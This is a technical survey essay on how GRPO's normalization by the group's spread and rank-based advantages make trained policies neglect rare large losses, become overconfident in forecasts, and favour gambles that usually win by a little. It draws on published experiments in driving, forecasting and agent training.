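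In the last three rows of the table, the policy settles where groups contain, on average, about 1.4 to 1.7 outcomes of −100. If these outcomes become rarer, too many groups contain none, and in those groups the disaster option looks best.

In a very large group, one response has little effect on its own divisor. The group's mean and standard deviation are nearly fixed, so the trainer converts every reward to an advantage with nearly the same linear function, and options are again ranked by average reward. Vojnovic and Yun derive this limit, in which GRPO's objective becomes the policy's expected reward divided by the standard deviation of rewards under the previous policy. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that the remaining error in the update shrinks in proportion to $1/G$, provided that the rewards are not too heavy-tailed. The shares in the table fall at about the same rate once groups are large.

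The rarer the bad outcome, the larger the group needs to be. If the disaster option lost 10,000 once in a thousand tries, instead of 100 once in ten, its average would still be about −8. But the lone safe sample's average score would become positive only at a group size of roughly 8,000, and nobody trains language models with groups that large.

Larger groups help even less with the jackpot option. A lone jackpot sample among safe ones scores −2.1 on average in a group of eight, and its average score is negative at every group size, so a policy that seldom takes the jackpot option learns to take it less often. With groups of 64, training moves the policy in the right direction, toward the jackpot option, only if it starts out taking that option more than about 23% of the time. Without the division, a policy could also stop taking the jackpot option, but only through bad luck early in training.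 With the division, the average update makes a policy that seldom takes the option take it less often, so more training makes the problem worse.

These calculations follow the average update and ignore noise, but a similar method has predicted the results of training language models. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studied a bonus for giving varied answers, which leads the policy to divide its probability between two answers. Dividing by the group's spread changed the predicted split by up to 0.19, and the splits in trained 9-billion-parameter models were within 0.01 of the predictions.

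### A risk attitude that neglects rare events

A policy trained with GRPO in small groups takes a gamble with a rare, terrible outcome and refuses one with a rare, wonderful outcome, so it would buy neither insurance nor lottery tickets. People tend to do the opposite. Tversky and Kahneman found that people overweight small probabilities, which helps to explain why they buy both.

Dividing by the spread can make the policy favor or avoid uncertainty only when the outcomes are lopsided. Suppose the policy chooses between a sure 0 and an even chance of 1 or −1. For every possible group, there is an equally likely one in which every gamble has the opposite result, so all the advantages have the opposite sign. The average update is therefore zero.

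This preference also doesn't depend on whether the outcomes are gains or losses. Adding a constant to every reward leaves every advantage unchanged, so the policy prefers the disaster option to the safe one just as strongly if the three possible rewards are 1,001, 1,002 and 900. By the shift test, the policy has a risk attitude but no reference point.

### What happened in systems with graded rewards

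Dividing by the group's spread can affect the safety of a driving planner. In *Plan-R1*, Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how human drivers move, then used GRPO to teach it explicit rules. A collision or leaving the road reduced the reward to zero. Otherwise the reward was a weighted sum of scores for comfort, keeping to the speed limit and making progress. They compared ordinary GRPO with a version that subtracts the group mean but divides by a fixed constant instead of the group's spread. All scores are out of 100.

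| | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | Fixed divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 94.8 | 93.9 | 97.3 |
| Staying on the road | 94.6 | 96.9 | 97.3 |
| Keeping to the speed limit | 96.6 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| Making progress | 91.6 | 94.1 | 91.9 |
| Overall | 85.6 | 88.7 | 91.2 |

GRPO improved the planner overall but made it slightly worse at avoiding collisions, even though a collision reduced the reward to zero. Tang and colleagues attribute this to dividing by the group's spread. After the first stage of training, nearly 80% of the groups contained no safety violation, and the trajectories within those groups differed mainly in minor matters such as comfort.

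For example, in one scene seven of eight trajectories might earn 0.9 while the eighth crashes and earns 0. In another, seven might earn 0.9 while the eighth is slightly jerky and earns 0.89. After the division, the crash and the jerky trajectory both score −2.65. With a fixed divisor, the crash would count 90 times as much. Scenes without crashes are far more common, so most of GRPO's training signal comes from jerkiness.

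This distortion is between scenes, whereas the disaster option relies on a distortion between responses to the same prompt. Both occur because a large loss increases the spread that the trainer divides it by. The planner's rewards also had a floor, since a crash could take away at most the reward the car would otherwise have earned.

Raising the penalty for a disaster doesn't solve the problem. A lone disaster in a group of eight already scores close to −2.65, and a heavier penalty can't push it below that. It only brings the other seven scores closer together. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analyse a related problem in training with safety constraints. The trainer combines the task reward with a penalty for each kind of violation, and raises a penalty's weight when that violation is too frequent. If the trainer adds these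 terms before dividing by the group's spread, they all share one divisor, so changing one weight also changes how much the reward and the other constraints count.

Girgis and colleagues instead divide each term by its own spread and then apply the weights. A lone violation still has a standardized score of $\sqrt{G-1}$, but the weight now multiplies that score, so the trainer can make the violation count more relative to the task reward. They tested this in a grid world where a fifth of the tiles were lava and the agent also had to keep its battery charged. The target was at most 1% violations of each kind. Learning was more stable than with a shared divisor. They also report better adherence to constraints in a driving benchmark and a mathematics task. They acknowledge that the method does not exactly preserve the original objective.

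Removing the division can backfire. *GDPO* (2026) trained models to call external tools, with one reward for making the correct call and another for using the required format. With ordinary GRPO, the output had the correct format 76% of the time. Without the division, this fell to 0%, averaged over five runs, while accuracy fell only from 30.2% to 29.3%. Dividing each reward by its own spread gave the best results, with 81% correct formatting and 32.8% accuracy. If a trainer drops the division to protect against disasters, the model may fail to learn a smaller reward that the division had been amplifying.

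A milder change is to divide by the spread of the whole batch. Suppose a batch has 512 responses, including one disaster sample in a group of eight, and the other 511 rewards have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the disaster sample's reward is −100, the batch's standard deviation rises to about 4.6, and the sample scores about −19. If its reward is 2, it scores about +0.9. Its average score is then about −1.1, so the policy correctly learns to avoid the disaster option. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, go further and divide by the spread of all past rewards for users with similar tastes. They did this to keep common tastes from overwhelming rare ones, but a long record would also keep a single extreme reward from changing the divisor much.

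None of these experiments included a rare and very large loss. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used GRPO to train a language model on a choice like the one between the safe and disaster options, with outcomes drawn independently for each response. It follows from the formula that such a model would learn to prefer the disaster option, but nobody appears to have checked this. The test would be simple, requiring only a prompt with two options and a random number generator as the grader.

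### When the extreme score is a mistake

The extreme rewards so far have been real, but a reward model's extreme scores may be errors. Suppose a flawed reward model gives a certain kind of nonsense the same payoffs as the jackpot option, a score of 100 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, while a sensible answer always gets 1. Maximizing the average score would teach the model to write nonsense, while GRPO with small groups would teach it to avoid nonsense. Neglecting rare events then protects against the flaw, but this protection fails if the model finds a kind of nonsense that gets a high score every time.

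*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows why some protection against extreme rewards is desirable. Its experiments stretched a reward model's scores, making very high ones more extreme without changing their order. As training raised the stretched scores, response quality, measured by a separate reward, improved and then collapsed. The paper proposes a different penalty for drifting from the reference model as a remedy, so it doesn't show that dividing by the group's spread would have prevented the collapse.

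Dividing by the group's spread works less well for small scoring errors than for large ones. If all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, most of the differences in their scores are noise, and dividing by a small spread magnifies it to the size of a real difference. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes this argument and reports that removing the division improved results with noisy reward-model scores but made little difference with right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics.

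Even when dividing by the group's spread limits the effect of a large error, it also shrinks the differences among the other responses. Li and colleagues took 5,000 saved groups of 16 responses, scored by a reward model, and shifted one score in each group by 16 times the overall standard deviation. After ordinary normalization, the differences among the other 15 advantages shrank to 3.6% of their original size. Replacing the mean with a more robust estimate of the centre did not help, because the outlier still inflated the divisor.

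Because a rare high reward can dominate a small group, *MC-GRPO* (2026) replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median distance from the median. One extreme reward hardly changes either number. This preserves the differences among the ordinary responses, but the outlier's score no longer has a limit. Li and colleagues prove that any method that divides all the rewards in a group by the same number either lets the outlier's score grow without limit or loses the differences among the others.

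Their method avoids the trade-off by compressing each reward's distance from the centre before dividing. In the test with 16 responses, it kept 52% of the differences among the ordinary ones. In training on mathematics with a reward model, this change alone raised average accuracy over five benchmarks by 1.0 point, though accuracy fell on one of them. The full method, which also changes how the trainer measures the policy's drift between updates, gained 4.0 points. It also gained 2.1 points with a rule-based checker, where rewards are bounded and extreme scores can't occur. Robustness to outliers therefore probably explains only part of the improvement.

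The method would not train a policy to avoid the disaster option. Under its formula, a lone disaster sample among 15 safe ones scores close to +4 when its reward is 2 and close to −4 when its reward is −100, for an average of about +3.2. Ordinary GRPO gives it an average of +3.1. Both formulas treat a real loss of 100 the same as a grading error of that size, so a trainer who wants to ignore grading errors but learn from real losses needs information that the scores do not contain.

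## Dividing by the group's spread when all samples share one chance event

Larger groups make a GRPO-trained model choose the disaster option much less often when chance decides each response's outcome separately, but they don't help when one event decides the outcome for the whole group. Forecasting is the clearest example. If a model answers "Will it rain in Paris on Friday?" eight times, Friday's weather determines how all eight answers are scored.

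### Forecasts of yes-or-no events

Bereket and Leskovec trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no event. If the model gives a probability $\hat p$, its reward is $\log \hat p$ when the event happens and $\log(1-\hat p)$ when it doesn't. For a forecast of 0.9, the reward is −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't. This reward is a strictly proper scoring rule, so reporting the true probability gives a higher average reward than any other forecast.

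Their first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. Each category had a true rate of "yes" answers, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each question got one answer drawn at that rate. The "language model" was a table of parameters that took the category as input and output one of 99 forecasts, from 0.01 to 0.99. This model can represent the right answer exactly, so a large error must come from the training method.

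The second experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on real biological data. In a laboratory study, researchers had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down about 2,000 genes and recorded how the activity of other genes changed. The model received the name of one gene, along with 15 marker genes that described a pattern of activity. It then estimated the probability, from 1% to 99%, that turning down that gene would strongly affect the pattern. Each group had four responses, and the test genes were not in the training data.

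Bereket and Leskovec measured calibration error by sorting the forecasts into ten bins. In each bin they compared the average forecast with how often the event happened, then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts.

| Method | Calibration error, artificial | Accuracy, artificial | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
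| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

On the artificial questions, GRPO settled on 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. If the true rates are spread evenly, such forecasts differ from them by about 0.24 on average, which matches the measured error. Accuracy hardly changed because it depends only on whether a forecast is above or below 50%. But the model could no longer distinguish a 60% chance from a 95% chance. A randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't 75% of the time with GRPO and 82% of the time with the other methods, counting ties as half.

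Bereket and Leskovec varied PPO's limit on how far one update can move the policy, as well as the number of updates per batch. The results barely changed, so the limit did not cause the overconfidence. In the gene experiment, GRPO's reward on validation data began to fall early in training. The researchers still tested it at the same late point as the other methods because they wanted to know where it would end up. Stopping when the validation reward peaked would probably have produced a less overconfident model.

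### Why bold forecasts win

A bold forecast, like the disaster option, usually does slightly better than the alternative but sometimes does much worse. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. An honest forecast of 0.7 scores −0.36 if it happens and −1.20 if it doesn't, while a bold forecast of 0.99 scores −0.01 or −4.61. The bold forecast does better by 0.35 seven times out of ten and worse by 3.40 the other three times. Its average score is −1.39, compared with −0.61 for the honest forecast.

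Every response in a group faces the same outcome, so the divisor is the spread of scores under that outcome. For large groups, Bereket and Leskovec derive the approximate average advantage of a forecast $\hat p$:

$$p\,\frac{r(\hat p,1)-\mu_1}{\sigma_1} \;+\; (1-p)\,\frac{r(\hat p,0)-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

Here $p$ is the true probability, and $r(\hat p,1)$ and $r(\hat p,0)$ are the forecast's rewards if the event happens and if it doesn't. The policy's rewards have mean $\mu_1$ and spread $\sigma_1$ if the event happens, and mean $\mu_0$ and spread $\sigma_0$ if it doesn't. If the two spreads were equal, dividing by them would only change the step size.

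They become unequal once the policy leans towards "yes". Suppose a group has two forecasts, 0.8 and 0.9. The 0.9 forecast earns 0.12 more than the other if the event happens and 0.69 less if it doesn't. With a true chance of 70%, it is worse by 0.125 on average. After dividing by the group's spread, the 0.9 forecast scores +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't. That averages +0.4, so the policy moves towards 0.9.

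The policy then becomes bolder, which increases the spread under "no" relative to the spread under "yes" and further shrinks the penalty for being wrong. Bereket and Leskovec estimated the advantages for a true chance of 70% with groups of 1,000. When the policy gave all forecasts equal probability, GRPO's estimates were close to the exact advantages. When the policy was concentrated around the true chance, its estimates were too high for bolder forecasts, and this error was larger when the policy was already overconfident.

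A short calculation shows where the process ends. Suppose all the forecasts lie close to some value $c$. Within such a narrow range the reward is nearly a straight line, with slope $1/c$ if the event happens and $-1/(1-c)$ if it doesn't. Dividing by the spread removes the steepness of both lines and leaves only their directions. If a forecast lies $z$ standard deviations above the group's average, its average advantage is about

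$$p\,z - (1-p)\,z = (2p-1)\,z$$

The result no longer depends on $c$. If the event is more likely than not, higher forecasts get positive advantages whatever the policy's current forecast, so training pushes the policy to the highest forecast allowed. Without the division, the average push is proportional to $p/c - (1-p)/(1-c)$, which is zero when $c = p$, so the forecast settles at the true probability.

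The same calculation applies to other scoring rules, such as the Brier score, which penalizes the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. Its slopes are $2(1-c)$ and $-2c$, and dividing by the group's spread removes their steepness too. In their appendix, Bereket and Leskovec estimated the advantages under the Brier score and found the same bias. They expected overconfidence with strictly proper scoring rules in general, but trained models only with the log-likelihood.

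### Two options and one shared event

The calculation becomes exact when the policy has only two options. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ responses in a group pick option X and the rest pick option Y, and one event decides what each option pays. Every X response then earns the same reward $x$, and every Y response earns $y$. An X response lies $(x-y)(G-k)/G$ from the group mean, and the standard deviation is $|x-y|\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Its advantage is therefore

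$$\frac{(x-y)(G-k)/G}{|x-y|\,\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G} = \pm\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}$$

with a plus sign if X pays more in that event and a minus sign if Y does. The difference in reward has cancelled, whether it was a gain of 1 or a loss of 101. What remains depends only on how many responses picked X. (With $k=1$, the result is the limit of $\sqrt{G-1}$ that applies to any single response.) On average, the advantage of X is this square root times the chance that X wins minus the chance that it loses. The policy moves towards whichever option wins more often, at every group size and from any starting point.

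The policy ends up always taking the disaster option, even with a million responses per group, because that option beats the safe one in 90% of events. It abandons the jackpot option, which loses to the safe one in 90% of events.

Adding the same constant to every outcome changes nothing, so this is again a risk attitude rather than reference dependence. Adding one constant to all the rewards in good events and a different one to all the rewards in bad events also changes nothing, because each group contains only one kind of event.

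Dividing by the spread of the whole batch helps less here than with independent outcomes. Suppose a batch has 512 responses, and one group of eight faces the choice between the safe and disaster options. The rewards outside that group have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If four of the eight take the disaster option, the average update correctly moves the policy away from it. If seven do, a bad event gives all seven a reward of −100, which raises the batch's standard deviation to about 11.8. Dividing by this shrinks the safe option's lead in that event to 8.6. Since the event happens only 10% of the time, that lead no longer outweighs the disaster option's lead of 1 in the remaining 90%. A policy that already takes the disaster option nearly every time would keep doing so. Subtracting the group mean without dividing avoids the problem.

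### Later work on forecasting

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (*AlphaBet*, October 2026) repeated the comparison with a much larger model, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air, which they trained on 1,028 past events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model searched a news archive limited to articles published by the forecast date, then gave each possible outcome a probability. Many questions had more than two possible outcomes. The event's actual outcome determined the rewards for all 16 responses in a group.

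They trained with the Brier score and with the log-likelihood, each with and without the division, and tested all four models on later events. Their version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. With the Brier reward, the model scored 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. With the log-likelihood reward, the scores were 0.779 and 0.687. The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made its forecasts worse. As in the earlier study, accuracy did not differ significantly.

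The Brier comparison exaggerates the effect on probabilities. The model trained with the division gave 121 unusable answers out of 3,188, against 3 without it, and each unusable answer got the worst possible score. By a rough calculation, these answers account for about half of the gap. But in the log-likelihood comparison, both models gave similarly few unusable answers, and the gap was just as large. When Ye and colleagues compared only questions that both models had answered properly, the difference remained significant with both rewards. Dropping the division also did not cause the collapse in formatting that *GDPO* found in its tool-calling experiment.

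Ye and colleagues also extended the theory to events with any number of outcomes. In large groups, dividing by the spread has the same effect as training on distorted probabilities. Each distorted probability is the outcome's true probability divided by the spread of scores under that outcome, with the results rescaled to add up to 1. For a yes-or-no event with a true chance of 70% and forecasts clustered near 70%, the distorted target is about 84%. Once the forecasts reach 84%, the target moves to about 93%. With more outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another. In their runs, the distortion made the forecasts too sharp. The proof assumes that every response relies on the same evidence, which was not quite true of models that did their own searches.

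They also show that multiplying all the rewards under one outcome by a positive number leaves the normalized advantages unchanged. So a trainer can't make the model especially careful about missing a flood by multiplying the rewards by ten whenever a flood occurs.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) also dropped the division in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, to preserve the incentive to report honest probabilities. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events with five different scoring rules. Calibration error fell from 0.110 before training to 0.043 with the log-likelihood and 0.057 with the Brier score, but only to 0.095 with a rule that mainly distinguishes between forecasts near 50%. They did not train a version with the division, so their results don't show how much it would have hurt. But the calculation for narrow clusters suggests that it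 would have made the five rules almost interchangeable, since they differ mainly in how steep they are at each probability.

### Replayed markets and noisy labels

Any agent that trains on recorded history can face the same problem. Suppose a trading agent chooses how much to invest in a fund that gains 1% in nine weeks out of ten and loses 20% in the tenth. The fund loses 1.1% a week on average. If every attempt in a group replays the same week, profit is proportional to the amount invested. The largest investments get the highest advantages in a good week and the lowest in a bad one. Dividing by the group's spread cancels the size of the gain or loss, so a crash affects training no more than a good week does. Since 90% of weeks are good, the agent learns to invest as much as it can.

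Noisy labels also create a shared event, because the trainer compares the whole group with one recorded answer, which may be wrong. This is harmless if there are two possible answers and the reward is 1 or 0, since the answer marked correct more often also has the higher average reward. It matters if the model may decline to answer. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". A model whose answer has a 70% chance of being marked correct should decline, because the average reward for answering is −0.5. But if every response in the group either gives that answer or declines, answering gets the higher reward 70% of the time, so GRPO teaches the model to answer, and would do so even if the reward for a wrong answer were −400.

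*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) trains an agent to decide whether to ask for clarification when a speaker's words are ambiguous. It samples four attempts at each recorded conversation and divides by the group's spread. The speaker's intended meaning is presumably the same in all four. If the penalty is small for asking and large for misunderstanding, the two-option calculation predicts that the agent will stop asking once its best guess is right more than half the time. Whether it does depends on the reward and on how much the four attempts vary.

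### Simulators that share a random seed

A simulator's chance events come from a random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. Two runs with the same seed and the same actions have the same chance events. Many systems that train agents give all the attempts in a group the same starting conditions. *ROSE* (2026) describes this as part of how GRPO works with agents, and *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization* (2025) relies on it to compare actions that different attempts took in the same situation. *TRACE* (2026) starts every attempt in a group from the same seed, so the attempts differ only because of randomness in the model's output. It also normalizes the advantages.

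Starting every attempt from the same state does no harm if the agent can see all of that state, because it is then part of the prompt. But if the seed fixes the hidden order of a shuffled deck of cards, every attempt that draws a card gets the same one, and the draw is a shared event. Many training tasks have no randomness after the start. An example in rLLM's *frozen lake*, a documentation page for an agent-training framework, turns off random slipping in a game about crossing ice. A trainer who turned slipping on would have to check whether all the attempts slip at the same moments.

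Sharing luck makes comparisons between attempts fairer. If one attempt fails because a server was down and another succeeds because it was up, the difference in reward is partly luck. Sakib (2026) tested this in *Luck Is Not Skill* with a 2-billion-parameter agent that handled customer requests in a simulated back office. In one condition, where a quarter of the agent's tool calls were liable to fail, such failures explained 33% to 38% of the variance in reward at the start of training. Attempts that take different actions can get different random numbers for the same event even with the same seed, so Sakib tied each random number to a particular event, such as the second time the agent tries to open a given order.

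All the runs divided advantages by the group's spread. Agents trained with shared failures completed 66.8% of the test tasks, compared with 61.8% for agents trained with independent failures. Shared failures led to better results in all three pairs of runs, but the study missed its preset main target for learning speed. In a second condition, the grader wrongly failed 10% of successful attempts, and sharing those errors made almost no difference to learning. A shared error gives the whole group a reward of zero, so the policy learns nothing from it. An independent error can penalize one correct attempt among eight, with an advantage of about −2.5.

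This is some evidence that shared seeds are safe when the reward is success or failure. It is little evidence about rare, large losses, because no attempt could earn less than zero. Sakib also proves that sharing seeds leaves the average update unchanged when the trainer only subtracts the group mean, but can change it when the trainer also divides by the group's spread. A trainer who skips the division can therefore share seeds without changing what the policy maximizes. Sharing seeds will probably make the update less noisy, but Sakib constructs a case in which it more than doubles the variance.

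## Scoring responses by rank or against the rest of the group

GRPO divides by the group's spread, which in some cases removes all information about the size of a gain or loss. Methods that score a response only by its rank in the group always remove this information. A policy trained this way learns to win comparisons, and the option that wins most often can be very bad.

### Ranks in place of rewards

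Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, replaced GRPO's advantages with ranks. Their method sorts the $G$ responses to a prompt by reward and then ignores the rewards. The best response gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced in between:

$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4\,(\rho_i - 1)}{G-1}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the response's rank, with 1 for the best. In a group of eight, the scores for neighbouring ranks are 0.57 apart. In the earlier group with rewards from 2 to 9, the best response gets a score of 2 and the second-best gets 1.43, and both scores stay the same if the reward of 9 becomes 9,000.

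Choi and colleagues designed this for tasks such as summarizing and chatting, where a reward model scores the responses. Reward models learn from comparisons, so their scores are a more reliable guide to which of two responses is better than to how much better it is. Ranking the responses keeps their order and discards the size of the gaps between their scores.

The argument is reasonable, but the sizes of score differences do carry information. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which treats the difference between two scores as the log-odds that a person would prefer the first response. A difference of 3 means a 95% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 0.1 means a 52% chance. After ranking, both can count as one step. If all eight responses are about equally good, their order is mostly noise, but ranking still spreads them from −2 to 2.

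Ranks matter less when answers are either right or wrong. If tied responses share the average of their ranks, each correct answer in a mixed group scores $2G/(G-1)$ more than each wrong one, regardless of how many are correct. Scoring by rank is then the same as subtracting the group mean and multiplying by a constant, so it removes the extra weight that GRPO gives to very easy and very hard prompts.

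Scoring by rank is older than language models. Evolution strategies, which make random changes to a program's parameters and move towards the changes that worked best, have long used ranks so that one extreme score can't dominate an update.

### How well ranks worked

Choi and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3 at each of three sizes, one with GRPO and one on ranks, using 128 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. GPT-5 then compared responses from the two versions after the same number of training steps, judging each pair on five criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness. The response that won on more criteria won the comparison. The table shows how often the version trained on ranks won, averaged over the checkpoints and three sampling temperatures.

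| Model | Summaries | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 55% | 51% |
| 4 billion parameters | 53% | 53% |
| 8 billion parameters | 57% | 53% |

The advantage is small but fairly consistent, though it didn't always last. With the middle-sized model on summaries, ranks won about 57% of comparisons in the first third of training and 50% in the last third.

Training on ranks had a clearer advantage in speed, reaching GRPO's best validation reward in roughly half as many steps. At that point, the judge rated the two models about equally good. Some of the speedup may come from larger updates. With eight responses, the average squared advantage is 1.71 with ranks and 1 with GRPO, and Choi and colleagues report that the policy trained on ranks also drifted from its starting point faster. They compared the methods after equal numbers of steps, so the results don't show which method improves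 the model more for the same amount of drift.

A win rate is also a poor way to detect the main danger of training on ranks because, like the training, it ignores how much better one response is than another. A way of summarizing that is slightly better nine times out of ten but invents a dangerous medical claim the tenth time would win 90% of its comparisons. The average validation reward does depend on the size of these differences, and it was also higher with rank-based training, so nothing that bad seems to have happened here, at least by the reward model's scores.

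### The chance of beating another draw

A response's rank is one plus the number of groupmates that beat it, so the formula above is the same as

$$A_i = 2 \times \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{G-1}$$

where the wins and losses are against the other $G-1$ responses. Those responses come from the current policy. On average, then, a response's advantage depends only on its chance of beating another draw from that policy, and group size affects only the noise. GRPO has this property in groups of two, as Vojnovic and Yun showed. Ranks extend it to groups of any size.

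The disaster option beats the safe option nine times out of ten. If a tie counts as half a win, its average advantage is 1.6 higher than the safe option's however often the policy already takes it, so the policy ends up taking it every time. With ranks, even a group of a million wouldn't prevent this, whereas with GRPO and independent outcomes, a group of 1,000 would be enough for the policy to take the disaster option only about 1.4% of the time.

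The result is just as bad when all three options are available. The disaster option beats the jackpot option 81% of the time, because it wins whenever it pays 2 and the jackpot option pays 0. It therefore usually beats each of the other two, and the policy settles on it even though it is the only option that loses money on average.

A trainer can't fix this by making the penalty larger or by passing the rewards through a curve that weights losses more heavily, because any transformation that keeps the rewards in the same order leaves their ranks unchanged. Adding a constant to all the rewards also keeps their order, so ranks within a group stay the same under the shift test.

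The calculation still has something like a reference point. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a reward of $x$ is higher than the reward of a new response sampled from the current policy. The average advantage of a response that earns $x$ is $4F(x) - 2$, so $F$ acts as a value function. If the policy's rewards cluster around a typical level, $F$ is steep near that level and nearly flat far above and below it, much like the diminishing sensitivity in prospect theory.

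For example, an agent might choose between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 6. If the current policy almost always earns 5 by doing something else, the sure 4 loses every comparison and gets −2, while the gamble wins half of its comparisons and averages 0. If the policy almost always earns 3, the sure 4 gets +2 and the gamble still averages 0. The same gamble therefore scores better than the sure 4 when both average less than the policy's usual reward, and worse when both average at least that much.

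The shift test doesn't detect this because the policy's usual result shifts along with everything else. It would show up if the trainer compared responses with something fixed. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) studies objectives that do this by maximizing the chance of beating a fixed anchor, such as a set of responses from another model. If the anchor's reward is always 3, the policy takes the sure 4, which always wins. If both options then drop by 2 while the anchor stays at 3, the sure option gives 2 and always loses, while the gamble gives −2 or 4 and wins half the time, so the policy gambles. This is true reference dependence, with the anchor's reward as the reference point.

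It disappears under the Bradley–Terry model, where each response has a single strength and its chance of winning depends only on the difference in strength. The strongest response then has the best chance against every opponent. *Preference learning made easy* proves that all the objectives in its family then have the same solution, whatever the anchor. A gamble between 0 and 6 doesn't have a single strength in this sense, because it is as likely to beat a sure 5 as a sure 3.

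### When no option is best

Comparisons with the current policy can also leave training with nowhere to settle. Suppose a policy chooses between three gambles, each with three equally likely outcomes:

| Option | Outcomes | Average | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | B, 5 times in 9 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | C, 5 times in 9 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | A, 5 times in 9 |

The first row follows from the nine equally likely pairs of outcomes from A and B. A's 2 and 4 each beat only B's 1, and A's 9 beats all three of B's outcomes, so A wins five of the nine pairs. The other two rows work out the same way.

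If the policy takes A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, their average advantages under the rank formula are

$$\tfrac{2}{9}(b-c), \qquad \tfrac{2}{9}(c-a), \qquad \tfrac{2}{9}(a-b)$$

When a policy mostly chooses A, C has a positive advantage and becomes more common. Once C is the usual choice, B has the advantage, and once B is, A has it again. Only an even mixture gives all three an advantage of zero, and the average update doesn't lead there from any other starting point. With very small steps, the policy circles the mixture indefinitely, so the option the finished model prefers depends on when the trainer stopped.

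The cycling does no harm in this example because every option averages 5. If the 9 were 900, option A would average 302, but every comparison would have the same result. The policy would keep cycling and give up A each time C overtook it, while a method that compared averages would settle on A.

A scores better than B if the policy usually takes A, but worse if it usually takes C. This reversal can't happen with only two options, because the gap between their average advantages is then the same however often the policy takes each one.

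It is unclear whether real training produces such cycles. They can't occur if each response to a prompt always gets the same reward, because the highest-scoring response then wins every comparison. They can occur when rewards involve chance and the possible outcomes of different responses overlap in certain ways, or when people's preferences are circular. A judge that compares summaries on five criteria and takes a majority vote can also produce a cycle, even if its judgement on each criterion is consistent.

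### What contest theory predicts

Economists have studied rank-based rewards for decades, because firms promote their best performers and investors move money to top-ranked funds. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) models workers who compete for a prize and choose both how hard to work and how risky their output is. The workers take too much risk and make little effort. Giving the top prize to the most moderate output instead of the highest can reverse both results.

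According to *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, a contestant should choose a riskier performance when fewer than half of the contestants win and a safer one when more than half do. The contestant should also try to differ from the others when there are few winners and to resemble them when there are many.

To see why, suppose seven responses earn a sure 0 and the eighth takes an even chance of 1 or −1. If only the best response gets a prize, the risky response wins it half the time, four times its one-in-eight share. If every response but the worst gets a prize, the risky response misses out half the time. With evenly spaced rank scores, these effects cancel and the risky response averages zero. Trainers can therefore make a policy seek or avoid risk by changing how much the top and bottom ranks count.

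These results mostly concern symmetric gambles, in which a good surprise is as likely as an equally large bad one. The disaster and jackpot options are lopsided, so a different branch of the theory applies. In *Skewing the odds*, Noe and Fang (2015) let contestants choose any distribution of performance with a given average. They found that rank-based rewards favour strategies that win by a little and lose by a lot. For instance, against an opponent who always scores 5, a contestant who scores 0 with a probability of 0.2% and 5.01 otherwise still averages 5 but wins 99.8% of the time. The disaster option has the same shape but a much worse average.

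Once all the contestants reason this way, none can rely on a predictable opponent. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) covers this case for any set of prizes. Contestants choose distributions of performance with a long upper tail if the gaps between prizes grow towards the top, and a long lower tail if the gaps shrink. In a laboratory experiment, people who could draw their own distributions on a screen mostly behaved as predicted.

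The rank formula corresponds to the case in between, with equal gaps, where the equilibrium is a uniform spread of scores from zero to twice the average. If the average is 5, scores run from 0 to 10, and a score of 100 wins no more often than a score of 10. A contestant who scores 100 with a probability of 5% and 0 otherwise also averages 5, but wins only 5% of the time.

When a language model is trained this way, the responses in a group are samples from one policy, not separate people with their own interests. But *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* proves that, for a simple policy with a finite list of answers, training can settle only where the condition for a symmetric equilibrium holds, meaning that each answer still in use does equally well against the others. The economists' equilibria are symmetric, so they help show where training could settle, although the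 example with A, B and C shows that it may not get there.

Other assumptions fit less well. Contestants in the theory can choose any distribution with a fixed average, but a policy can choose only from the distributions available in its task, which usually have different averages. The theory also needs a lowest possible performance, which Fang and colleagues set at zero. Without this floor, a contestant could nearly always win by a wide margin and keep the same average by taking an enormous loss on rare occasions. A mathematics problem has a floor because a wrong answer gets 0, but a trading agent that can borrow money may not have one.

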